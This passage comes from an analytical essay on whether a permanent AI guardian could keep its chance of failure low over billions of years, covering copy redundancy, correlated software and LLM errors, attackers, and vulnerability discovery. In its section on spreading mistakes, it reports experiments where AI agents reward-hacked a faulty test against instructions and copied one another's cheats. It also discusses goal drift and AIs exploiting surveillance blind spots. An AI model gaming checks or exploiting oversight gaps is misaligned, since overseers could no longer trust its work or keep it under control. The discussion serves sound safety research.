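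His complaint about safety technology still applies. To protect the Earth from asteroids, people would have to learn to deflect them, and someone could use the same skill to aim one at the Earth. The joint model rules out the worst case by assuming that β is greater than α. Under this assumption, a society can always become safer by keeping its consumption fixed and spending every gain from new technology on safety. Without it, a society can escape catastrophe only if its consumption falls towards zero. Nobody has shown that the assumption holds for the most dangerous technologies.

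Thorstad also doubts that governments would choose the best policy, since each country would rather let others pay for the world's safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn their conclusions about faster growth.

### A guardian that sets its own safety budget

A guardian with no rivals would not have that problem, and it would not need to wait for people to get rich. If it held consumption at today's level in the simulation and spent every later gain on safety, the hazard rate would fall by 2% a year from the start, and humanity's chance of lasting forever would be about 95% instead of 65%. The rate would reach one in 100 million per century after about 800 years, when technology had improved ten-million-fold.

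But the hazard in this model comes from the world's technology, and the planner never fails or changes its goals. A change in goals is one of the main ways a guardian could fail. It can add more copies, tests and inspections, but if its values have already shifted, it will choose what to add according to the new values. It might then use the safety budget to defend its new goals.

The planner also knows how much each sacrifice reduces the risk. A guardian would have to estimate this for its own failure rate, and it could learn little about that rate from its record if failures were extremely rare. The assumption about β and α would also have to hold for the guardian itself, so that its checks improved faster than its growing complexity created new ways to fail. Whether it holds depends on how minds and software behave as they grow, and a richer society's preference for safety is no evidence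 that it does.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish the risk of introducing a new technology from the risk of having it. If the only risk came from introducing technologies, the safest course would be to stop all development. A guardian that rewrites itself faces both kinds of risk. Any rewrite could go wrong, but if the guardian stops rewriting itself, it keeps whatever failure rate it has. It would do best to stop only once that rate was low enough for the rest of the future, and it would need some way of knowing when that was.

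### When nobody knows the rate

Thorstad's billion-year example assumes one constant rate for ten million centuries. By the same method, a constant risk of 20% would give humanity a 10⁻⁹⁶⁹ chance of lasting a million years, roughly the span of a typical mammal species. Odds that extreme come from treating the rate as certain. Someone who is unsure of it should average the chance of survival over the possible rates:

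S(N) = p₁(1 − r₁)^N + p₂(1 − r₂)^N + …

Here p₁ is the probability that the rate is r₁, and so on. As N grows, the terms with high rates vanish, and the chance of survival approaches the probability that the risk is negligible.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a guardian's failure rate is negligible and a 90% chance that it is 1% per century. The average rate in the first century is then 0.9%. The table compares this guardian with one whose rate is certain to be 0.9%.

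| Age | Chance of lasting this long, rate unknown | Chance if the rate is certainly 0.9% | Risk in the next century, rate unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 100% | 0.90% |
| 1,000 years | 91.4% | 91.4% | 0.89% |
| 10,000 years | 42.9% | 40.5% | 0.77% |
| 100,000 years | 10.004% | 0.012% | 0.0004% |
| 1 million years | 10% | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | practically 0 |

For the first thousand years the two are almost indistinguishable. After about 22,000 years, a guardian that is still working is more likely than not to be one of the safe ones. The values in the last column fall fast enough for their sum to converge, so the condition for surviving forever holds. But neither kind of guardian gets safer with age. The 10% was there from the start, and the risk falls only because most of the unsafe guardians have failed by then.

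The economist Martin Weitzman used the same mathematics for discount rates, which economists use to reduce the value of future benefits. He showed in 1998 that if the right rate is uncertain, planners should discount the far future at close to the lowest rate they consider possible. Shulman has applied this to existential risk, arguing that the value of the long-term future lies in the scenarios where cumulative risk stays limited. The philosopher Christian Tarsney also allows for uncertainty about the ongoing risk of extinction when he estimates how much the far future should count.

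Matthew Rendall makes the case against Thorstad most fully in *Extinction risk and longtermism*. He starts from the Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, which assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction. That gives humanity a 90% chance of lasting a century but less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting ten thousand years. Rendall finds the one-century figure plausible but the ten-thousand-year figure much too low. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's rate is at least ten times too high, and Rendall suggests giving both estimates equal weight.

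Averaging over two possible rates, with Ng's at 0.01% a year, raises the chance of lasting ten thousand years to 18%. It doesn't help a permanent guardian, because even at 0.01% a year the chance of lasting a million years is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Averaging helps only if one of the rates is low enough to give the guardian a reasonable chance of lasting the whole period.

Rendall therefore needs a case in which the danger nearly disappears, and he appeals to a guardian. He argues that some of the danger from superintelligent AI comes from the transition and may not persist if humanity gets through it. A friendly superintelligence with a permanent advantage over all competitors might then neutralise the other existential risks. Thorstad demands a permanent reduction in risk, and Rendall answers that "[a] benign singleton might do that." He puts the probability that something will secure humanity's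 long-term survival at 5 or 10%. That estimate covers space settlement and unforeseen developments as well as a singleton, so his figure for a guardian alone would be lower.

A commenter asked why Rendall had chosen 5% rather than 0.5% or 50%. Rendall replied that the figure was his subjective judgement, that he felt confident 0.5% was too low, and that 5 to 10% might not be high enough.

### What the probabilities rest on

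Thorstad replies to arguments of this kind that assigning probabilities to models does not replace arguments for them. In an online discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, he agreed that the risk could fall fast enough, but said that people should think carefully about why it would. A risk that falls as 1/n² falls fast enough, so he overstated the requirement when he suggested in the same discussion that most models need the risk to fall at least exponentially.

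One participant in the discussion replied that there are no strong arguments for the rival hypotheses either. Humanity's long survival shows that the risk used to be low. If it is high now, it could stay high or fall again, and the weakness of the arguments for a fall is not enough to put the probability of one below 10%. Another participant pointed out that the risk might also rise steadily, oscillate or wander at random, and that in many of these cases it stays high. The first then conceded that general considerations might justify 90 to 99.9% confidence that there won't be a short time of perils followed by safety. That leaves a probability of 0.1% to 10% that there will be, which extends from well below Rendall's figure to the top of it.

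The low-risk case also has to be far safer than people usually imagine. One of Thorstad's readers assigned a probability of at least 5% to a short period of danger followed by a long safe one. The reader's example was ten centuries at a 10% risk per century, followed by a risk of one in a million per century. Humanity would then have about a 1 in 63,000 chance of lasting a billion years. Multiplying that chance by 5% gives less than one in a million.

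Estimates of the far future's value can stay large even when the risk is much higher than that. According to a *Summary* of Thorstad's paper on mistakes in such estimates, he adjusted Tarsney's model by assuming that each planet takes a thousand years to settle. The model then favours work on existential risk only if the risk of extinction stays below about 0.145% per century, a limit almost ten times lower than before. At 0.145%, the chance of lasting a million years is about 1 in 2 million. A future can be valuable on average even if it almost certainly ends within a million years, so a risk below Tarsney's limit is little evidence of permanence.

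A guardian's estimated chance of lasting depends almost entirely on the probability given to extremely low failure rates. Suppose someone thinks the failure rate lies between 1% and one in a trillion per century, and considers each factor of ten in that range equally likely. The guardian then has a 47% chance of lasting a billion years but only a 1% chance of lasting until star formation ends. If the range extends down to one in 10²⁰, the chance of lasting until star formation ends rises to 43%. No observation of today's AI could establish where the lower end of the range should be.

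Thorstad is right that this choice needs an argument, but pessimists need one too. Someone who gives a guardian less than a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting a billion years has to be almost completely certain that its failure rate can't become low enough, and Thorstad doesn't try to show that in his papers. Copying and error correction could lower the rate if the copies fail independently and the guardian's goals stay intact. Accident records can show how far engineers have cut failure rates in practice.

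The reply from uncertainty is more useful for judging whether the future is worth protecting than for deciding whether to rely on a guardian. Even a 10% chance of a future lasting billions of years could make that future enormously valuable on average. But people who rely on the guardian in the table accept a 90% chance that its failure rate is 1% per century, and at that rate it has even odds of failing within 6,900 years. Rendall's reasoning also implies that humanity has some chance of lasting without a guardian, so it supports building one only if the guardian makes the low-risk case more likely.

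## Whether copies fail independently

Copying can make a guardian's failure rate fall exponentially with the number of copies, but only for failures that affect one copy at a time. Adding copies does not change the probability of an event that disables all of them at once.

Suppose that separate accidents practically never destroy all the copies, but one shared cause has a one-in-a-million chance per century of doing so. As with any constant risk of that size, the chance of lasting a billion years is

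(1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000,000 ≈ e^(−10),

or about 0.005%. Copying therefore helps only as far as the builders can also make shared causes rare.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers who design safety systems for industrial plants often estimate shared causes with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. As Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain, it splits the failure rate λ of each unit into two parts:

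λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ.

A fraction β of each unit's failures come from shared causes that disable every unit together, and these occur at rate βλ. The rest occur at rate (1 − β)λ and disable one unit alone.

The table applies the model to copies that each have a 10% chance of failing per century.

| Copies | Chance that all fail in a century, no shared causes | The same chance with β = 1% |
|---|---|---|
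| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.08% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.20% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.100% |

With a β of 1%, going from one copy to three cuts the risk about fifty-fold, but going from three to ten only halves it. The remaining 0.1% comes from shared causes, so more copies cannot reduce it.

These copies would need a β of about one in ten million to reach a failure rate of 1 in 100 million per century, which gives a 90% chance of lasting a billion years. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety electronics, has a checklist that gives β values of 0.5% to 5% for signal-processing units and 1% to 10% for sensors and for devices such as valves, so even the lowest value is about 50,000 times too high.

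Those values come from expert judgement about industrial equipment, and nobody knows what β would be for a guardian. The model's assumption that a shared cause always disables every unit is also pessimistic. But under the model, builders can lower the risk by reducing λ as well as β. If β stayed at 1%, they could reach the same target by reducing each copy's chance of failing to one in a million per century.

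### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Worn-out parts often fail separately, but every copy of a program contains the same mistakes. In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming as a remedy. Several teams independently write programs from the same specification, and a computer runs them all and takes the majority answer. If the teams make unrelated mistakes, the majority will almost always be right.

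In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether mistakes in separately written programs are unrelated. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program first had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

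Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined all affected programs from both universities, which are about 3,000 miles apart.

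Algirdas Avizienis, an inventor of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the student programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment had worked too casually and tested too little. They pointed to their own experiment with six programs, in which identical faults were rare. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults does not test independence. The six-program experiment had not checked whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict. A group led by NASA, which included one of the critics, later checked this in 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

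The critics' claim that redundancy helps was better supported than their claim that programs fail independently. In the 1986 data, single programs failed on about 0.07% of inputs, while groups of three that voted failed on about 0.004%. Voting made failures about 17 times rarer, which was much less than the improvement expected if the programs failed independently.

### Situations that are hard for everyone

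Programmers can share mistakes without sharing any information. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programs people might write that would fail on x. The chance that one randomly chosen program fails is the average of θ over the inputs. The chance that two independently written programs both fail is the average of θ², and

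average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If two programs failed independently, the chance that both fail on a random input would be the square of the average chance that one fails. The actual chance is higher by the variance in that failure chance across inputs, so two programs fail together more often than independent ones would whenever some inputs are harder than others.

Suppose that programs fail on 1 input in 10,000 on average. If all inputs are equally hard, two programs fail together on 1 input in 100 million. If instead all the failures come from 1 input in 5,000, and each of those inputs makes half of all programs fail, two programs fail together on 1 input in 20,000. That is 5,000 times as often, although the average failure rate is the same.

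Eckhardt and Lee worked through an example with a less extreme spread of difficulty, which they made up because nobody had measured one. Five programs reduced the failure rate about a hundredfold, whereas independent failures would have reduced it more than a hundred thousandfold. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion took 17 programs instead of five.

Even when failures are correlated, adding programs pushes the failure rate of the majority vote towards zero if fewer than half of all possible programs fail on each input. If more than half fail on some inputs, adding programs makes the majority more likely to get those inputs wrong, and the failure rate has a floor at roughly the frequency of those inputs.

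Sandberg and Armstrong make a similar point about backup copies. If the shared risk shrinks as the number of copies grows, a guardian can make up for the correlation by adding more copies. Even if it had to square the number of copies, it would need only 256 instead of 16 after a billion years.

Exact copies of a guardian that receive the same information and reason in the same way reach the same conclusion about any situation they have to judge. Either every copy is right or every copy is wrong, so a thousand copies have no better judgement than one. Copies with different memories, or with some randomness in their reasoning, would sometimes disagree, and a majority vote could then correct a mistake that only a minority made.

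A flaw in the copies' shared goals would be harder to catch, because they would judge one another's plans by the same flawed standard. A plan that harmed people could look correct to all of them.

### Mistakes that AI systems share

A guardian might combine several AI systems from different developers instead of copying one. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 23 AI models, each writing the missile program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial tests. When these 48 programs were run on a million inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times. If they had failed independently, this would have happened about 115 times.

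Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that encloses them. Using a different programming language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had some failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Ron and colleagues also simulated voting in every possible group of three programs. Voting removed mistakes that only one program made, which cut the average number of failures from 387 per program to 131 per group and the worst result from 10,469 to 419. About 68% of the groups never failed. Those that did averaged about 416 failures, almost the same as the worst group, so one shared mistake probably caused nearly all the remaining failures.

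Language models also tend to choose the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they picked wrong answers at random. In a second comparison, with 349 models and more choices per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

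Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The agreement may therefore reflect the questions as much as any similarity between the models. It still matters for voting, since a wrong answer can win only if more than one model gives it. If more accurate models continued to agree more in their errors, the very capable minds in a guardian would make more similar errors than today's models do. However, a pattern among models from 2025 and earlier is weak evidence about superintelligence.

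### Mistakes that spread

The models in these studies worked separately. Copies of a guardian would have to communicate to compare answers and repair one another, so mistakes could spread from one copy to another.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents received programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the faulty test.

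When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among agents who saw a shared record showing that a teammate had cheated and that the automatic check had accepted the work, 94% cheated. If three agents each cheat independently 7% of the time, a majority of them cheats about 1.4% of the time, so a majority vote is a good safeguard. At 94%, a majority cheats 99% of the time and the vote is useless.

Catching cheats did not fully stop cheating from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the rejected cheats in the record cheated anyway. They had seen a method that worked. A guardian that detected a corrupted copy might therefore need to keep the other copies from reading what that copy had written.

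Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours, with no labels showing whether the check had accepted it. Over the next three rounds, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30%. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12%.

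Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation, at 70% against 32% for agents who had not seen one. The gap was much smaller when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, at 39% against 32%. This is some evidence that a guardian should start fresh copies for important decisions.

These experiments show how separate agents can come to fail together, but we cannot estimate β for a guardian from them. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. An agent may also copy a forbidden shortcut without changing its goals.

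In real incidents, it is harder to tell whether agents influence one another or share a tendency. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which bad behaviour seemed to spread through a message board, but the agents probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Under either explanation, a guardian's copies would fail together.

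### The price of making copies independent

Physical separation is the simplest defence. Sandberg and Armstrong give the example of copies that all orbit one unstable star and would be safer spread across several stars. But separation slows repair. Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of failing per century. If the survivors replaced lost copies every thousand years instead of every century, the guardian would need 49 copies to be as safe as it was with ten.

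Isolating the copies is feasible, but distance does not remove a flaw they already share, as with guardians isolated by cosmic expansion. Cutting communication would also block warnings and useful discoveries along with bad ideas.

The several independent copying systems that Sandberg and Armstrong describe add "some extra complexity", and they too can share faults. Suppose two such systems must agree before replacing anything, and each has a 0.1% chance per century of approving a fatal error. If their errors are independent, the chance that both approve one is 1 in a million. If 1% of each system's errors are shared (a β of 1%), the chance rises to about 11 in a million, and building both systems to the same design could raise it much further.

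Diversity in design offers more protection, because it can guard against mistakes in reasoning. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. One such agent in a team of other models could have reported the fault. But Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did, so builders may not know in advance which design will resist cheating.

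Writing N versions of a program costs about N times as much as writing one, although AI has made each version much cheaper. For a guardian, the larger drawback may be that the builders have to get the goals right in every design. If each of five designs has an independent 1% chance of having bad goals, the chance that most of them have bad goals is about 0.001%, but the chance that at least one does is 4.9%. Diversity therefore makes the guardian safer if a majority can restrain a bad member, but more dangerous if one bad member can do irreparable harm.

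Some industries avoid diverse equipment because it is more complex and makes maintenance mistakes more likely. The builders of a guardian would also struggle to measure how much independence they had gained. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required reliability is extremely high.

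### Disagreement between different designs

Diverse systems can disagree even when all of them are working. In an experiment before Knight and Leveson's, correct programs appeared to fail because they rounded numbers differently. Knight and Leveson therefore gave every programmer the same function for comparing numbers. The function prevented false alarms, but its limited precision contributed to the shared fault with cosines. In the 2026 experiment, the same function made some programs fail because the specification left open which of two equivalent ways to measure an angle to use.

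Voting also limits how different the programs can be. The six programs that Avizienis and his colleagues studied had to produce comparable intermediate results, so the specification prescribed much of how they worked. Knight and Leveson argued that this left the designs practically identical. Minds that reason in very different ways may have no comparable intermediate steps, in which case they can vote only on the final decision.

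Some systems that run two programs switch to a safe state when the programs disagree. Swedish railway signals turned red in that case, and the flap controls of the Airbus A310 disconnected. A guardian may have no such state, because doing nothing could be fatal if a threat is already under way.

The number of minds that had to agree would therefore matter. Suppose that three minds each have an independent 1% chance of wrongly approving an action and a 1% chance of wrongly blocking one. If all three must agree, they wrongly act one time in a million but block about 3% of necessary actions. If any one can act alone, they wrongly act about 3% of the time but block only one necessary action in a million. A majority rule gives about 0.03% for both errors. The guardian could require unanimity for irreversible actions and let any one mind start a defence that the others could undo, but some threats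 might call for an irreversible response.

A rounding error can be checked against a correct answer, but a disagreement about values may not have one. One mind might accept more risk to preserve people's freedom while another would restrict people to keep them safe, and both might have reasoned correctly. If builders gave every mind the same goals to avoid such conflicts, all of them would share any flaw in those goals. Minds with different goals could expose one another's flaws, but they might also stop cooperating over millions of years.

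## Whether opponents keep the failure rate from falling

A fault that disables every copy of a guardian may happen very rarely by accident, but an opponent would look for it and trigger it on purpose. Opponents could include human conspirators, rival AIs and alien civilizations. If they improve as fast as the guardian does, its failure rate may never fall.

### How an attack differs from an accident

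Suppose a guardian decides correctly in all but one in a trillion situations, and meets a million new situations each century. If the situations arise by chance, it makes a fatal mistake about once in a million centuries. But an opponent who knows of a situation the guardian gets wrong can create it tomorrow. The guardian's average error rate is therefore a poor measure of its risk from attack.

Opponents can also wait until the guardian is undefended. Suppose it has three copies, and each is off for repairs on a random 1% of days. All three are off together on about one day in a million, so an accident on a random day would almost never coincide with one of these days. But such a day comes about once every 2,700 years, and an opponent who can see the copies' status can wait for the first one to attack.

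Opponents adapt to repairs too. If a guardian has ten equally weak points and its engineers fix one, the risk from random accidents falls by a tenth, but the risk from an opponent who can choose among the other nine does not fall.

The guardian can deter opponents, arrest them or settle their grievances, an advantage it lacks against accidents such as asteroid impacts.

### Attempts and their chance of success

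A simple model multiplies two numbers. Let a(t) be the number of serious attacks per century at time t, and p(t) the chance that any one of them causes guardian failure. While the product is small, the hazard rate from opponents is

h(t) = a(t) × p(t).

If the guardian faces ten attacks per century and each has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, the hazard rate is 1 in 100,000 per century, and the guardian has a 37% chance of lasting ten million years. For a 90% chance of lasting a billion years, each attack could have at most about a one-in-a-billion chance of succeeding.

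Suppose the hazard rate p depends only on the ratio of the guardian's defences to its opponents' skill. If both double every century, the ratio stays the same and so does p. The biologist Leigh Van Valen gave a similar explanation in 1973 for why species seem to go extinct at a constant rate. Each species keeps adapting, but so do its competitors, predators and parasites.

The hazard rate falls if the guardian increases its lead over its opponents. Suppose p is inversely proportional to that lead. If the lead grows in proportion to time, the hazard rate falls roughly as 1/t, which is too slow to give the guardian any chance of lasting forever. If the lead instead grows by 1% per century, the risks over all time add up to about a hundred times the first century's risk. In the example above, that total is 0.1%, so the guardian has a 99.9% chance of lasting forever.

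The hazard rate also falls if attacks become rarer, and it would reach zero if they stopped. But attacks could become more common if people settle space in every direction, because the number of settlements can grow as the cube of time and each might produce attackers. The chance of success per attack would then have to fall faster than the inverse fourth power of time for the sum of the risks to be finite.

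### How a guardian could end the contest

Finnveden and colleagues argue that a sufficiently powerful institution could stop serious attacks. They imagine one that starts with uncontested military and economic power and can build any number of loyal AIs. Those AIs would run its power stations, factories and army, so nobody could bring it down by refusing to work. An opponent would have to do something actively harmful, which the institution could watch for.

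At the extreme, the guardian could assign one AI to watch each person and each AI it did not trust. A 2022 paper put the cost of renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain at about $10 an hour and predicted that the price would fall a long way. If loyal AIs came to far outnumber people, watching everyone would take only a small part of the economy.

A serious attack would probably take many steps, and the watchers could notice any of them. If they have a 50% chance of noticing each step, independently of the others, an attack with 20 steps goes unnoticed about one time in a million, and an attack with 30 steps about one time in a billion. But if the attacker knows of a blind spot that hides every step, the number of steps makes no difference.

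Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance might be enough. The institution would mainly need to keep others from building extremely destructive weapons and from leaving for parts of space where they could build a rival power. People could still change its policies by voting.

They see two difficulties. An AI may not understand what a more capable AI is doing, so the institution would need to have the most capable AI, perhaps by banning anything better. The second difficulty, their "main uncertainty", is cybersecurity, because a hack might cause worldwide damage in a centralised world but could not in a decentralised one.

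Bostrom argues that every singleton can solve global coordination problems. An arms race is one such problem, so a singleton could at least stop governments from paying for better attacks.

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom defines the "wise-singleton sustainability threshold" as the level of ability at which a patient singleton, careful about existential risks, could take over much of the accessible universe. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's notes on the book, this threshold appears to be low, and humanity's present intelligence would be enough to meet it.

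This is encouraging about accidents and natural disasters, but it does not apply to opponents, because a singleton as Bostrom defines it here has none. In the model's terms, he assumes a(t) is zero and asks what else could go wrong. A guardian would have to bring a(t) to zero and keep it there.

### Rivals close to home

A guardian would have to hold off very many potential rivals. If ten billion people live in each century, about 10¹⁷ people will live over a billion years. For the guardian to have a 90% chance of lasting that long, the average person's chance of destroying it can be at most about one in 10¹⁸.

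An average that low is possible if almost nobody has any chance of succeeding. A single person with ordinary tools cannot destroy a government today, and a guardian could prevent anyone from getting better ones. The average depends more on access to dangerous technology than on how many people would like to attack.

Of the guardian's potential opponents, its own AIs would have the most access to its systems. If the guardian uses them to watch people and untrusted AIs, it depends on their loyalty, and they know where the surveillance has blind spots. If the goals of one of these AIs drift, it becomes an opponent that already has this access and knowledge. Surveillance can therefore reduce the risk of rebellion only about as far as the guardian can keep its own AIs' goals from drifting.

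### Settlements too distant to police

A message takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. A guardian on Earth would learn about a weapon on the far side of the galaxy long after someone had used it.

Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that settling the galaxy is dangerous. Spreading out protects people against local disasters, but each new settlement adds to the chance that one of them will use a technology that might destroy them all, such as self-replicating weapons or a machine that deliberately sets off vacuum decay.

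Stone's follow-up, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, quotes Toby Ord on the scale of the problem. If nobody can defend against a danger, 100 billion settled star systems have as much total exposure to it in one century as a single system would have in 100 billion centuries. For them to have a 90% chance of lasting a billion years, each system's risk of starting such a disaster would have to average about one in 10¹⁹ per century.

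Stone concludes that a disaster is effectively certain even if each system's risk is very low. This repeats Hellman's mistake about nuclear war, because risks that stay above zero can still have a finite sum. The dangers are also speculative. Stone gives vacuum decay a 50% chance of being possible, and the follow-up puts the chance that any such danger is real at 20% to 70%, "depending on the day". One commenter on the essay thinks that most of these disasters either allow a defence or depend on doubtful physics. Stone has moved partly towards this view, and now expects defenders rather than attackers to have the advantage in conflicts between star systems. A defensive advantage would help against weapons, but not against vacuum decay, which has no known defence.

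Another commenter suggests that fast probes flying apart in many directions would put some settlements beyond the reach of any one disaster. Speed alone would not be enough, because a bubble of decayed vacuum grows at almost the speed of light and would eventually overtake slower ships. Cosmic expansion could keep settlements out of its reach, but only if they were already very far apart.

Stone's own solution is a governing system close to a guardian, and Stone remarks that some of its requirements "basically describe God". The system would have to travel with the settlers or ahead of them, know every route to a galactic disaster, detect anyone who took one, be able to stop them, and be impossible to overthrow.

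The follow-up looks for a less demanding alternative. It argues that the danger comes from settlements that are powerful, numerous and free to develop in different directions, and that removing any one of these conditions would greatly reduce it. For example, a law could limit each settlement to less energy than it would need to cause a disaster, or the founders could send the same AI to every star so that all the settlements behaved alike.

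If the same AI were sent everywhere, every copy would have the same flaws. And if each star system needs a local guardian, there would be 100 billion guardians able to start a disaster, so the limit of one in 10¹⁹ per century applies to them as well. A guardian that kept humanity to a few neighbouring systems would have a much easier task, but it would have to prevent anyone from ever leaving.

### Alien civilizations

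A guardian cannot outnumber, watch or forbid rivals it has never met. Finnveden and colleagues consider alien civilizations the most likely thing to disrupt an otherwise stable institution, since they might already be stronger than it when the two first meet.

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson and three colleagues estimated that we could meet a fast-expanding alien civilization in about 200 million to 2 billion years. They argue that humanity appeared surprisingly early in the history of the universe because some civilizations expand quickly and fill the space around them, so species like ours can only arise before they arrive. They based their estimate on this argument, the timing of major steps in the evolution of life on Earth, and the absence of visible aliens.

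Finnveden and colleagues cite a later version of the model in which the first sighting is probably billions of years away. If Hanson and his colleagues are right, a guardian meant to last a billion years has a substantial chance of meeting aliens. If that chance is 50%, and 20% of such meetings would be fatal, aliens alone add about 10 percentage points to the guardian's total risk, which is almost all the risk it can have and still be 90% likely to last.

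The estimate depends partly on whether astronomers could see expanding aliens. Hanson and his colleagues inferred from our seeing none that aliens expand fast, since slow expansion would give us more time to notice them. But *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that expanding machines might be very hard to detect. If so, an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence that nobody is expanding nearby.

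Aliens would matter much less if defenders could always hold territory they already occupied. Finnveden and colleagues leave open whether defenders could, because that depends on the limits of technology. A guardian could prepare by gathering resources before meeting any aliens, but it would not know how much it needed.

### Flaws in old software

There is no record of attacks on a guardian, but people have spent decades searching the same pieces of software for security flaws, which are mistakes an attacker could exploit. If fixing these flaws leaves fewer to find, reports of new ones should become rarer.

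In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla found no convincing decline in the rate of vulnerability discovery in three of the four operating systems he studied. He could not rule out that the rate stays constant for long periods.

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter examined OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers make security a priority. They tracked the flaws already in the May 1998 version for seven and a half years. People reported 58 of these flaws in the first half of that period and 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter estimated that the interval between reports grew from about 20 days to about 42.

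Ozment and Schechter tried seven mathematical models of how the rate of discovery might fall, and only one passed their tests. In that model, the rate eventually falls as 1/t, the borderline case in which the total number of flaws found still grows without limit. If that continued, then after a thousand years people would still be finding one of the original flaws about every eight years. But they also estimated that 68% of the original flaws had already been reported, which implies that there were only about 130 in total and that discoveries would eventually stop. Their data cover too short a time to show which is right.

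They also could not measure how many people were searching for flaws or how skilled they were, so reports might have become rarer because fewer people were looking. Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 2020 in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?* The number of known flaws per line of OpenBSD code fell in almost every release, but newly written code was not reliably safer than before. The gains came from repairing old code, and a guardian that kept rewriting itself would have less old code to repair.

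Much better searchers arrived in 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. The flaw had been there for nearly the whole period of both studies. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

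The effect on the web browser Firefox was larger. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that one release in April 2026 fixed 271 flaws that the same model had found. Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with about 420 over the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. The monthly rate of repair rose about fourteen-fold. The flaws were already there, and nobody could have predicted the jump by extending the trend in earlier reports.

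Mozilla considers this good news. An attacker could previously spend months looking for one flaw that the defenders had missed, and that advantage disappears when flaws are easy to find. Elite human researchers could have found every flaw the model found. Mozilla therefore concludes that "[t]he defects are finite" and that defenders can find them all, as long as people can still understand the code.

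That first search did not find everything. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that a different company's model had found 81 more by November, though some may be in newer code. Comparing the counts over time is also getting harder, because Firefox now publishes a separate notice for each memory-safety flaw its own staff find, instead of grouping them (Braun and Kerschbaumer, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, 2026).

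If Mozilla is right that the stock of flaws is finite, a guardian's total risk from them could stay small forever. Suppose the guardian and its rivals search for the same flaws, and a flaw is dangerous only if a rival finds it first. If rivals do one millionth of the searching, they find about one millionth of the flaws first. With a thousand fatal flaws in total, the guardian's risk from all of them is about 0.1%, however long the search lasts. But if the guardian's rewrites add ten new fatal flaws each century, the risk is about 1 in 100,000 per century for as long as the rewrites continue.

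### Go programs that amateurs can beat

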